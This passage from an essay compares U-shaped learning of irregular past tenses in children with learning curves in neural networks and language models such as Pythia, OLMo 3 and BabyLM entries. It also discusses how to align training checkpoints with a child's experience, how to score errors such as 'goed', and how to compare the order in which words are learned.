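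A third weight, shared by only some of the verbs, could add a third rate of learning and allow a second turning point. So could nonlinearity, and stacking layers of weights is enough to make learning nonlinear even if each layer just multiplies and adds. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved this case exactly. Their example network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its answer for each property is a sum of contributions, one for each distinction in the data, such as animal versus plant or bird versus fish. Each contribution grows along an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes is roughly

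(τ/σ) ln(σ/ε)

where σ measures how much of the data the distinction explains, ε is its initial strength and τ sets the overall pace. Broad distinctions explain more, so the network learns them first. Once it has separated animals from plants, it gives the salmon some of the canary's ability to fly. When it later separates birds from fish, the mistake goes away.

Saxe and colleagues conclude that such curves should be common "even in a fixed, unchanging environment", since they occur whenever contributions to the same answer have opposite signs. The total error never rises during this process. The network accepts a temporary mistake about one fish because that is the fastest way to reduce its error on everything. Three contributions with alternating signs would give a full U. (The same work proves that a network with a single layer of weights never makes such temporary mistakes, but the proof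 assumes that different items share no inputs. "Go" and the regular verbs share *s*, which is how the two-weight learner escapes it.)

### A full U with fixed data, and a problem with its first part

Matthia Sabatelli looked for a full U-shaped curve with unchanging training data in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*. The network had to produce sin(2π*x*) for an input *x* between 0 and 1, except when *x* was between 0.55 and 0.70, where the target was 0.8 higher. Sabatelli trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units from 20 random starting points, each time for 1,200 passes through 256 examples, about 15% of them exceptions.

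The score was the average gap between the network's output and the regular value in the middle of the exception region. A gap of 0 means the network gives exceptions the regular value, and a gap of 0.8 means it gives them the correct one. The gap fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then recovered towards 0.8. Over the same period, the error on exceptions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2, rose several-fold and fell again, while the error on regular inputs kept falling. The gap dropped most when exceptions were rare, by about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the data and by almost nothing when they made up 40%.

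Sabatelli then kept the exceptions and changed the regular pattern. Two of the three new patterns also produced a U, but the last one produced almost none. A calculation from the formulas suggests why:

| Regular pattern | Drop in the gap | Gap for a network that always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | about 0.22 | +0.70 |
| Sine plus a faster sine | present | +0.89 |
| Sine plus a bump | 0.36 | +0.69 |
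| Cubic plus a faster sine | 0.005 | −0.48 |

An untrained network typically outputs values near 0, which in the first three problems is close to the right answer for the exceptions. In the plain sine problem, for example, the correct values in the middle of the region average about 0.1. The network may therefore look as if it learned the exceptions early when it mostly started out near them. In the last problem, where 0 is far from the exceptions, the U disappears. The early fall in error shows that some learning happened first, but "early acquisition" seems too strong a term for it. Lowering the exceptions by 0.8 would test this explanation, because it would put them far from 0 in the sine problem.

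Language models have the same problem with "went". An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability. If "went" is one token and "goed" is two, their surprisals are about 15.6 and 31.2 bits, so "went" is about 50,000 times as probable and the model passes the minimal pair before any training. Early in training, it will favour "went" because the word is common, which still isn't knowledge about the past tense of "go". A curve that starts high for these reasons and then dips has the same shape as Brian's, even though Brian had learned his first "went".

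### People and small networks on the same problem

Adults can show the same kind of dip when they learn something new. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad", with feedback after each answer. Six of the eight bugs followed a rule about one feature, such as wing shape, and two broke it. When the mixture of bugs stayed constant, accuracy on the exceptions was 44% over the first 48 trials, below the 50% expected from guessing, and later rose. The researchers also trained a network with 32 hidden units on each participant's sequence of bugs. All 63 networks trained on the constant mixture fell below chance on the exceptions.

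Changing the order of the bugs also affected people and networks in similar ways. These are the shares that followed both the rule and its exceptions in the final test:

| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Stay at a constant share | 44% | 41% |
| Become rarer and disappear | 19% | 29% |

To check that the match was not an accident, Rubruck and colleagues compared how people and networks were distributed over five strategies, such as following the rule alone. The average difference was 0.091. They then randomly reassigned the networks to the three training orders 5,000 times, and every reassignment gave a larger difference, typically around 0.120. This is a good control, but it shows only that the networks resemble people who had the same training order more than people who had a different one. It can't show that another kind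 of learner would have matched people less closely. The researchers had already tuned the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random answers to fit human accuracy. The match was also incomplete, since gradually adding exceptions made people slightly better at the regular bugs and networks slightly worse.

As in the two-weight learner with fixed data, accuracy starts at chance, drops and recovers. People and networks quite possibly share something, perhaps a tendency to learn simple patterns first. But a network with three inputs and 32 hidden units also shows this dip, so we can learn little from it about what is distinctive in human learning.

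### Double descent

Machine-learning researchers know a similar curve as double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that the error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger, and can do the same as training continues. *Double descent in human learning* (Said, 2023) compares this with overregularization. On Said's account, a child begins with few enough verbs to memorise, then learns a rule and extends it too far, and needs much more data to sort out the exceptions. Said does not equate the two, partly because children's setbacks usually affect a small set of items, while double descent affects overall performance.

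The errors in the middle are also close to opposites. In the version that unfolds over training, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it, error on new examples rises and then falls while error on the training examples keeps falling. The network fits accidents of its training data too closely. In overregularization, a learner instead relies too much on a general pattern and gets worse at "went", a word it keeps encountering. The two-weight learner makes its errors even though its data contains no noise and it faces no new examples.

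In both curves, some things are learned faster than others. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, attribute double descent to features that the network learns quickly and overfits, followed by slower features that bring the error down again. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that adjusting the step sizes of different layers can eliminate the double descent that occurs over training. A researcher can usually distinguish double descent from U-shaped learning by plotting the error on all held-out text. If that error falls smoothly while the model gets worse on "went", double descent is a poor explanation. Some researchers also use "double descent" for a temporary rise in the surprisal of a single word, which can cause confusion.

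### How often curves rise and fall anyway

Such temporary rises are a normal part of training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with new starting weights and a new text order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked the surprisal of a million tokens from text the models had not trained on. Average surprisal fell smoothly, but the curves for many individual tokens had sudden rises and falls.

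A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. All five runs used the same architecture and training text, so any dip that follows from word frequencies should appear in every run. Agreement between runs can rule out an unlucky random start as the cause of a dip, but it cannot identify the mechanism or show that a deeper developmental process is involved.

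Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by adding up all the rises along a smoothed version of each curve. Of the million examples, 269 were in both the 5% with the most forgetting and the 5% that the finished models predicted best. In 92% of these, the curve suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered, which means that the probability of the correct token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value and then came back. These curves are U-shaped, but the 92% doesn't show how common such curves are overall, because the researchers selected these examples for high forgetting and good final predictions. Forgetting was most common for rare words and for words that were improbable after the previous four. It was also high for the later pieces of words that the model splits up, which is a problem for anyone tracking "goed".

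Part of the explanation is that a model's predictions resemble different statistics at different points in training. Around step 1,000 they are closest to the frequencies of single words, then to those of word pairs, and then to those of longer sequences. A word can lose probability during these shifts even as the predictions improve overall. For example, "went" may become less probable after "Yesterday she" simply because the model has learned that "was" is a good continuation.

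Grammar tests show how easily someone could find a U by searching for it. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, plotted learning curves for 67 sets of English minimal pairs in four small models they trained themselves and six Pythia models:

| Shape of the curve | Small models | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then level | 33% | 46% |
| U-shaped | 12% | 4% |
| Ends in decline or never settles | 27% | 22% |

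The remaining curves were S-shaped or flat. This comes to about eight U-shaped curves for each small model and between two and three for each Pythia model, mostly in the smaller ones. A researcher who looked through all 67 tests could nearly always find a U-shaped curve to report. The percentages are also rough, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß sorted the curves by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials, from only 19 checkpoints per model. They report no repeated runs from different starting points.

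If a model's scores at 19 checkpoints varied at random with no trend, the lowest score would still fall between the first and last checkpoints 89% of the time (17 out of 19). Defining a U-shaped curve as "good at both ends and worst in the middle" is therefore useless without a minimum depth and duration for the dip.

Even a real dip can have a simple cause. In one of the tests, the grammatical sentence always contains a possessive such as "her", and the ungrammatical one contains a reflexive such as "herself". "Her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large collection of web text, so a model could pass by choosing the more frequent word. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found pairs of related tests whose curves were near mirror images. A general preference for one form would produce this pattern. For example, GPT-2 favours plural verbs early in training, which helps it with plural subjects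 and hurts it with singular ones.

### Guarding against a false U

Most of these problems come from deciding what counts after seeing the curves. Before opening any checkpoints, researchers should fix the list of verbs, the sentences and the definition of a U. For the past tense, a convenient score is the number of bits by which "went" leads "goed":

lead = log₂ [*p*(went) / *p*(goed)]

On this scale, Adam's worst month is about 4 bits. A definition could require the lead to rise above its level in the untrained model, fall by at least 1 bit for two or more consecutive checkpoints, and later regain its earlier height. Choosing these numbers in advance matters more than their exact values.

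Early success with "went" needs its own test, because a model could favor the word just because it is frequent. A model that has learned the verb should assign "go" a higher probability than "went" after "She wants to", and a lower one after "Yesterday she". If the same form is more probable in both contexts, the model is following frequency and has not yet learned a distinction it could later lose.

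Several runs help most if researchers use some to find the dip and the rest to test it. With the nine runs available for some Pythia models, they could use three to find the checkpoints where the dip seems to occur and then compare those checkpoints in the other six. If there is no real dip and each run is as likely to show a rise as a fall, all six will show a fall only once in 64 tries. The researchers should also run the same analysis on regular verbs of about the same frequency, comparing "pinged" with "pang" in place of "went" with "goed". If the regular verbs dip just as often, the curve reflects general instability, not exceptions. The researchers can also shuffle the labels "regular" and "irregular" among verbs of similar frequency a few thousand times, as Rubruck and colleagues did with their training orders, and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as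 the real one.

Finally, the errors have to move towards the regular form. When "went" loses probability, "goed" should gain more of it than "go", "gone" or a blend such as "wented". Sabatelli's measure includes this requirement, because the gap falls only when the network's output moves towards the regular answer. The dip that Kodner and colleagues found in English would fail this test, because it came from regular verbs that their network had treated as irregular.

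A dip that passes all these checks is real, and it is overregularization. The two-weight learner's dip would pass them too, except that the learner has no early success when its training data are fixed. A very simple learner is therefore worth running on the same verbs, with the same frequencies, to see how deep its dip is and which verbs it affects. If the simple learner predicts the language model's dips just as well, they are no reason to think the model contains anything more humanlike than a few weights learning at different speeds.

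## Matching training steps to a child's experience and scoring errors

Brian's "goed" period lasted about two months, shortly before his third birthday. To look for such a period in a model, a researcher has to decide which part of training corresponds to those two months. Matching by word count, the obvious method, leaves almost nothing to examine in the Pythia models.

### How much language a child and a model get

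*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive 10 to 100 million words during early development, while large language models often train on 1 to 10 trillion, which is 10,000 to 1 million times as many. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) roughly matches 10 million words to a child between two and five, and 100 million to a child of about twelve.

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The model passes 10 million tokens during step 5 and 100 million during step 48. Between those points, the developers saved checkpoints only at steps 8, 16 and 32, at about 17, 34 and 67 million tokens. Tokens are a little shorter than words. At 1.3 tokens per word, a common rule of thumb for English, the model passes 10 million words during step 7 and 100 million during step 62, and the same three checkpoints fall in between.

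Brian's two-month "goed" period is even harder to find in Pythia's training. A child who hears 100 million words in twelve years hears about 700,000 a month, or about 1.4 million in two months. A single Pythia step contains more text than that, so if we match training to experience by word count, Brian's whole relapse and recovery would have to happen within one update of the weights.

Pythia has also learned very little grammar by that point. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia models as they learned to match verbs to subjects. Up to about step 128, or 268 million tokens, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is the more common word. So it would mean little if such a model preferred "went" to "goed", or later stopped preferring it.

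### Choosing a clock

Tokens are a better measure of a model's experience than steps, because a step has no fixed size. In the first release of Pythia, three of the models trained on 4 million tokens per step and the others on 2 million, so at the same step number one model could have seen twice as much text as another. The developers retrained the models partly to remove this difference. The amount a step changes the weights also varies, since most training schedules raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later.

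Tokens are a better measure, but they depend on how a model divides up text. For a model that reads one letter at a time, 10 million tokens is only about 2 million words. Counting words avoids this problem but doesn't settle how to count repeated text. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, reading a thousand-word article ten times gives ten thousand words of exposure from a single article. A word of computer code or a research paper also counts the same as a word of everyday conversation.

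Another option is to line up checkpoints by loss, the average surprisal on text the model has not trained on. This is useful for comparing two models, because it matches a small model late in training with a large one early on. But because loss averages over every word, two models with the same loss may be good at predicting different things. Loss also can't be used to match a model to a child, because nobody can measure a child's loss on the same text.

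The remaining option is to match learners by skill. Adam's errors began around the time he became reliable with regular verbs, so a researcher could find the checkpoint at which a model begins to add "-ed" reliably to new verbs, then look at how it handles "went" just before and after. This compares the learners at a similar stage but hides how much experience each needed to get there, so a model could look childlike even if it needed a thousand times as many words as a child.

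A skill clock can also fail because the model never reaches the milestone. In an informal experiment, Blackwell, in *Rule or Rote?*, gave finished models a batch of made-up verbs. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model used "-ed" for 54% of them and the 2.8-billion-parameter model for 62%, though both scored 100% on familiar verbs. In Berko's study, 73% of the children said "ricked". If the milestone were 73%, these two Pythia models would have no checkpoint to line up with the children. (The materials differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.)

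For the past tense, I think it's best to order checkpoints by skill and report the number of words at each milestone. The milestone can't be the dip itself, because aligning the model's worst checkpoint with Brian's worst month would make the two curves match regardless of what the model had learned.

### Which released models are suitable

| Models | First checkpoint after the untrained model | Checkpoints from 10 to 100 million | Training text |
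|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million tokens | 3 | A broad English collection from 22 sources |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | about 4.2 billion tokens | 0 | Mostly web and academic text |
| BabyLM, 100-million-word track | 1 million words | 10 | Speech, subtitles, children's stories, simple articles |

OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. Its first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 1,000, when the model had already processed more than forty times as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard. The checkpoints are therefore useful for following late changes, but not for studying learning at a child's scale.

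BabyLM is an annual competition to train models on amounts of text that a child could plausibly receive. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants must save a checkpoint every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. The count is in words, including repeats, so it doesn't depend on how a model splits them into tokens. Brian's two months would still cover only one or two of these checkpoints, but they would span more than a single training update.

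The billion-word limit equals ten readings of a 100-million-word collection. The organizers introduced it partly because they consider it implausible that a child would hear every input hundreds of times. Even ten repetitions of everything is a lot compared with a child's experience. A model in the smaller track reaches 100 million words by reading the same 10 million words ten times, while a child hears new conversations over twelve years.

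The standard BabyLM collection also resembles a child's experience less than its size suggests. Only 28.4 million of its 100 million words are speech to children, and the rest includes 25.5 million words of children's stories and 15.3 million of Simple English Wikipedia. If a team shuffles the collection before training, its model trains on encyclopedia articles from the first step. Transcripts of speech to children are scarce. According to Feng and colleagues, the main archive of conversations with children contains only about 29 million words of English, and the largest record they had from a single family came to about 725,000 tokens.

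Pythia still offers ten runs from different random starting points for each version up to 410 million parameters, and its developers provide a tool for reading the exact text in every training step. Its checkpoints are also close enough together for a skill clock, provided a dip lasts long enough for the amount of training text to double. Researchers who train their own model can do better by copying the schedule of Chang and colleagues, who saved checkpoints 100 steps apart at first and gradually widened the gap to 25,000.

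### Scoring the errors

*Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models* (Haga, Sugawara and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of overregularization in models that learn from running text. Earlier networks were trained to turn a verb stem into its past tense, but these models were trained only to predict text, without labels matching verbs to their past tenses.

The researchers built 1,000 sets of three sentences from 65 irregular verbs. One set contains the correct "John wrote this article", "John writed this article", which adds "-ed" to the stem, and "John wroted this article", which adds it to the past form. The sentence to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice.

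Rules for generating wrong forms need checking by hand. The list includes "felled" as an error for "fell", "founded" for "found" and "singed" for "sang", which are all real English words with other meanings. These words are probably rare in speech to toddlers, but Pythia's training text contains plenty of them, so a model could give them a high probability for good reasons. The list also leaves out bare stems ("John write this article"), which children often produce.

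A fair comparison between a bare stem and its inflected form has to score what follows the stem. Suppose a model splits "pinged" into "ping" and "ed". The probability of "ping" then includes every case in which "ed" comes next, so the probability of "pinged" can never be higher. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) address this by scoring the full stop when they compare "I love books." with "I love book.", because "I love book" could be the start of "I love book clubs".

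The rest of the sentence also affects the score. In "John wrote this article", nothing before the verb indicates the past tense. A model that reads letter by letter may reasonably give "writes" a high probability, which also raises the probability of every letter in "writed" except the last. Haga and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their models' low scores. Beginning the sentence with "Yesterday" would reduce the problem.

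The U-shaped curve concerns verbs a child has already learned, so Haga and colleagues scored a verb at each step only if its stem and past form had both appeared in the training text by then. This filter requires only one occurrence of each form, but Brian had heard "went" many more times than that before he first said "goed". With Pythia's tool, a researcher could apply the same filter and also count how often each form had appeared.

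#### How splitting words changes the answer

Before training, a model assigns lower probability to longer forms. If it chooses among 32 characters and has learned nothing, each letter adds 5 bits of surprisal. "Had" therefore starts with 10 bits less than "haved", while "bought" starts with 5 bits more than "buyed". Models that use larger pieces start out favoring "went" over "goed" for the same reason, because "goed" splits into more pieces.

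Some researchers correct for length by averaging surprisal over the pieces, but this can reverse the result. Suppose "went" has a surprisal of 6 bits, and "goed" has 4 bits for "go" and 6 for "ed". The totals are 6 and 10, so "went" is sixteen times as probable. The averages are 6 and 5, which would make "goed" look more probable. Only the total corresponds to the probability of producing the word, so it is better to keep the total and measure how much it changes from its value in the untrained model.

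Splitting a word into tokens can also change when an error appears. Michaelov and Arnett separated verbs like "admire", whose singular form "admires" takes two tokens, from verbs with one token for each form. Models went through broadly the same phases on both groups, but generally later and with a smaller drop in performance on the two-token verbs. This is probably because a model choosing a one-token verb can use only the word just before it, while a model deciding whether "s" follows "admire" has to look one word further back.

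The same would apply to "goed". A model can correctly predict "ed" after "go" only by using earlier words, so a split form might produce a late or shallow dip for reasons unrelated to irregular verbs. Researchers should therefore group verbs by the number of pieces in each form and compare irregular verbs with regular ones that the model splits the same way.

Blackwell discusses another reader's objection that a model with "ed" as a ready-made token doesn't have to discover the suffix, whereas a child has to find it in a stream of sound. The model still has to learn when to use the suffix, but this difference makes it hard to compare when overregularization starts in models and children. A model that reads single letters has to assemble the ending itself, which is one reason letter-based models are better suited to this test.

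#### Why averages mislead

In Michaelov and Arnett's early checkpoints, a model that always prefers "is" gets every singular subject right and every plural one wrong. Its average is 50%, the same as guessing. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rises sharply for simple plural subjects but falls for sentences like "The athlete near the bikes is", where the model now favours "are" because of the nearby plural. Neither change is visible in the average, which rises slowly over this period.

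Averaging over irregular verbs can also hide a U-shaped curve. If "have" goes from right to wrong and back to right, while "build" stays wrong and "hurt" stays right, the combined curve may be nearly flat. Results for each verb avoid this problem but are noisy, so Haga and colleagues also grouped verbs by how their sounds change.

### What the models trained on child-directed speech did

Haga and colleagues trained two small versions of GPT-2, with 11 and 30 million parameters, which predict text from left to right. They also trained BabyBERTa, a model with 8.5 million parameters that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The training text was about 5 million words of American speech to children, 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia, or both. They trained each version from five random starting points.

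No version matched children when results were averaged over all verbs. In most of the left-to-right models that read single letters, accuracy followed a rough U between steps 200 and 4,000, but it typically began at or below 50% and finished near 50%, so these models showed neither children's early success nor their recovery. After its early training, BabyBERTa preferred the overregularized form more than 80% of the time.

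How words were split also mattered. The usual method divides text into larger pieces and left many past-tense verbs as single tokens, which might have kept the model from learning how verbs change. When the researchers forced the method to split these forms, the final share of correct choices rose, but only to around 60%.

They then sorted the verbs into classes that Bybee and Slobin had defined in 1982, in a study of the spontaneous speech of children between one and a half and five:

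| Class | Change in the past tense | Examples | Verbs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | none | hurt, shut | 3 |
| II | final "d" becomes "t" | build, spend | 3 |
| III | vowel changes, "t" or "d" added | keep, lose | 8 |
| IV | vowel changes, final consonant lost, "t" or "d" added | bring, have, make | 6 |
| V | vowel changes in a stem ending in "t" or "d" | write, find | 19 |
| VI | vowel changes as in "sing/sang" or "win/won" | drink, spin | 6 |
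| VII | other vowel changes | break, come | 15 |
| VIII | vowel changes in a stem ending in a diphthong | go, know | 5 |

Class IV produced the curve the researchers were looking for. The 11-million-parameter model trained on speech to children preferred the correct forms from about step 1,000 to step 2,000, then the overregularized forms until about step 4,000, after which the correct forms gradually recovered. But the model also preferred the wrong forms for a period before step 1,000, which has no counterpart in children, and the curve was still rising and falling when training ended.

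This improves on the flat or chaotic curves for the other classes, but "have" and "make" account for most of it. The class has only six verbs, and a U could have appeared in any of eight classes. It is also odd to find a childlike pattern of errors here, since children get about 90% of these verbs right.

The model was trained on 5 million words of text, repeated ten times over 12,000 steps, or about 1,200 steps per pass. Its errors lasted from step 2,000, in the second pass, to step 4,000, in the fourth. Those steps correspond to roughly 8 to 17 million words of exposure, which is close to preschool age by Desai and Nair's conversion, but that total counts the same text more than once.

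The learning rate is a bigger concern. It rose throughout the first 6,000 steps, so the entire U-shaped curve occurred while updates to the weights were getting larger. If the rate rose in a straight line, it was four times as high at step 4,000 as at step 1,000. Larger updates could disrupt a fragile preference for "had" even if the model had formed no new generalization about "-ed". Retraining the model with a shorter learning-rate warm-up would help distinguish the two explanations. If the dip then came earlier, the schedule probably caused it.

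Haga and colleagues found U-shaped curves and good final performance for the individual verbs "lose", "have", "make", "read", "break", "wake" and "come". They point out that these verbs need few spelling changes. "Read" needs none, although its vowel changes in speech. For a model that learns from letters, "read" belongs with "hurt" and "shut", so Bybee and Slobin's classes, which are based on sound, don't quite describe what the model has to learn.

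The errors matched children's only in part. The left-to-right models preferred "writed" to "wroted" throughout, and children also produce the first type more often overall. Kuczaj's older children shifted towards the second type, but the models never did. Haga and colleagues count this against the models, but I would give it little weight, given how few errors those children made. A more serious mismatch is that the models still preferred overregularized forms in five of the eight classes at the end of training. In class II they did so about 90% of the time, whereas even Abe's overall rate was only 23%.

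### Larger models and the 2026 morphology study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this test on the checkpoints of a large open model. Blackwell mentions an earlier experiment in which a curve fell without the expected hump of errors, but that result is informal. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examines a different error, using verbs in sentence patterns that don't allow them, such as "she cried the baby" for "she made the baby cry". The tendency to make this error was volatile during training, and the researchers left a systematic analysis for later. Running Haga and colleagues' sentences through Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take little compute compared with training a model, so the lack of a published study is surprising.

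The nearest work at that scale is by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, who tracked word forms in Pythia and OLMo 3. They used 32 pairs of endings, such as "He has called." and "He has call.", or "This book is mine." and "This book is my." None of the pairs compares an irregular past tense with its overregularized form, so the study can't show whether "goed" ever becomes more likely than "went". It does give a rough timetable for learning word forms in general.

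In Pythia, the average probability of the correct forms begins to rise before about 100 million tokens and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. The finished models give the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. OLMo 3 levels off later, between 10 and 100 billion tokens. It has no early checkpoints, so the start of its rise is unknown.

The plateau is measured only coarsely, because the study used just 27 of Pythia's checkpoints. Between 1 and 10 billion tokens, it used steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, and its next checkpoint was step 13,000, at 27 billion. It could easily have missed a brief relapse between these checkpoints. On a skill clock, though, a search for overregularization should concentrate on this range, and Pythia has checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 that the study didn't use.

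Individual items again differ from the average. All the Pythia models preferred "my" to "mine" after "This book is", probably because "is my" is a common sequence. After "Smiles indicate", the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "happiness" to "happy", but the 6.9-billion-parameter model didn't. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call this U-shaped learning, but the pattern comes from testing a single sentence on finished models of different sizes, none of which had learned the item and then lost it.

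### Why similarity to the final embedding is a weak measure of meaning

The study's main conclusion is that models learn word forms before word meanings. To measure meaning, the researchers compared the direction of each word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, at each checkpoint with its direction in the finished model. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion training tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it levelled off at about 2 trillion.

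The measure compares each checkpoint with the final one, so it must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, even for a model trained on randomly shuffled words. Pythia's learning rate also falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, which makes embeddings look settled because they change less from one checkpoint to the next.

The two plateaus suggest that something other than meaning is involved. Pythia levelled off after about 100 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, and OLMo 3 after about 2 trillion of its 5.9 trillion, so both levelled off about a third of the way through training. These are rough readings and the match may be a coincidence, but if learning word meanings only required a certain amount of text, OLMo 3 should have levelled off far sooner. A measure tied to the end of training would produce this pattern.

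Embeddings can also move without any change in how words relate to each other. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), which gives them a similarity of 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity to each other is still 0.8, but each has a similarity of 0 to its earlier embedding. If the rest of the network adjusted to the rotation, the model would process the words exactly as before, but by this measure it would appear to have lost their meanings.

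A better test is to compare the model's similarities between pairs of words with human ratings, as Feng and colleagues did. They used a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. A small GPT-2 model scored 0.05 on average when trained on one family's speech and 0.15 when trained on all twenty families' speech. The model trained on all twenty was also right on 67% of grammatical minimal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Applying the same comparison to Pythia's checkpoints could show whether the model's word similarities became more human during training, and the score could still be low at the end.

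## Comparing the order in which words and grammar are learned

Comparing the order in which things are learned avoids having to convert training steps into months. If children learn "ball" before "if" and a model learns "if" first, no way of converting steps into months will make the two orders match. But the order can depend on how researchers decide when a word or grammatical rule has been learned.

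### Turning learning curves into an order

Most of the evidence on when children learn words comes from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. Wordbank, an open database, collects the completed forms. For each word, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the share of children who say it at each age. The word's age of acquisition is the age at which the curve crosses 50%.

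An individual child doesn't have to learn words in the average order. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point to recordings of six children between the ages of one and three. On average, two of the children shared fewer than 20% of their first 100 words and about 40% of their first 1,000. Their grammars were much more alike. A single learner, whether a child or a model, may therefore fit the average order of words rather poorly.

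Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted the method to models. They trained four networks on books and Wikipedia. Two were transformers and two were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. One network of each type predicted words from the text to the left only, and the other used the text on both sides. For each of the 611 checklist words that their models treated as single tokens, Chang and Bergen collected up to 512 occurrences in text kept out of training. They computed the word's average surprisal across those occurrences at about 200 checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results.

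They counted a word as learned when the curve reached the midpoint between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for that word. In one LSTM, the two values for the word "for" were 14.9 and 4.4 bits, so the cutoff was 9.65 bits. The midpoint of the fitted curve itself would have been less reliable, because a curve can fit the data well and still start or end at an unrealistic surprisal. The curve for "for" started at 156,753 bits, which put its midpoint at 10⁻⁹·⁶ training steps.

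Once each learner has an order, the usual way to compare two of them is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose children learn five words in the order "ball", "dog", "shoe", "if", "which", and a model learns them in the order "if", "which", "dog", "ball", "shoe". The differences are 3, 1, 2, 3 and 3, their squares add up to 32, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 32)/(5 × 24) = −0.6. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

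### What decides when a word is learned

All four of Chang and Bergen's models learned "a", "and", "the" and "with" among their first words, and "giraffe", "kitty", "popsicle" and "yum" among their last. Children's first words include "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "yum", and they learn "if", "which" and "would" late.

To find out what lies behind these orders, Chang and Bergen predicted each word's age of acquisition from five of its properties. The table gives the direction of each effect that reached statistical significance:

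| | LSTM | GPT-2 | Two-way LSTM | BERT | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier |
| Words that occur in long sentences | – | later | later | later | later |
| Long words | earlier | earlier | earlier | earlier | later |
| Concrete words | – | – | – | – | earlier |
| Word class (noun, verb and so on) | matters | matters | – | – | matters |
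| Variance explained by all five | 93% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 43% |

Frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variance in when the models learned words, but only 1% for the children. Only the children learned words earlier when they were more concrete, meaning they referred to things one can see or touch. The children also learned shorter words earlier, while the models learned them later. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words are easier for children to say but tend to have more meanings, which would slow a model down. Word class also affected learning in GPT-2 and the one-way LSTM, but they learned nouns later than verbs and adjectives, whereas English-speaking children on average learn nouns first.

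Both the 90% and the 1% need careful interpretation. The children's figure is low partly because it pools nouns with function words such as "if" and "which", which are very frequent but which children learn late. This hides a strong effect of frequency among nouns. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) counted how often 225 Spanish nouns, with ages of acquisition between 16 and 30 months, occurred in recorded speech to seven children. The rank correlation between frequency and age of acquisition was −0.59. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variance.

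In models, the cutoff itself favours frequent words. "For" makes up roughly one in a hundred words of English text, so a model that predicted words only from their frequency would give it a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, well below the cutoff of 9.65. The word can therefore count as acquired during the early stage, when the model predicts mostly from single-word frequencies, even if the model has learned nothing about where the word belongs. "Lollipop" is so rare that its surprisal rises when the model learns word frequencies, and the model has to use context to bring it down again. With a cutoff at 90% of the way to the minimum, the surprisal of "for" would have to fall to 5.45 bits, and frequency alone would not be enough. Chang and Bergen tried cutoffs from 10% to 90% and found almost no change in the direction of any effect, so the cutoff may exaggerate the effect of frequency but probably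 doesn't create it.

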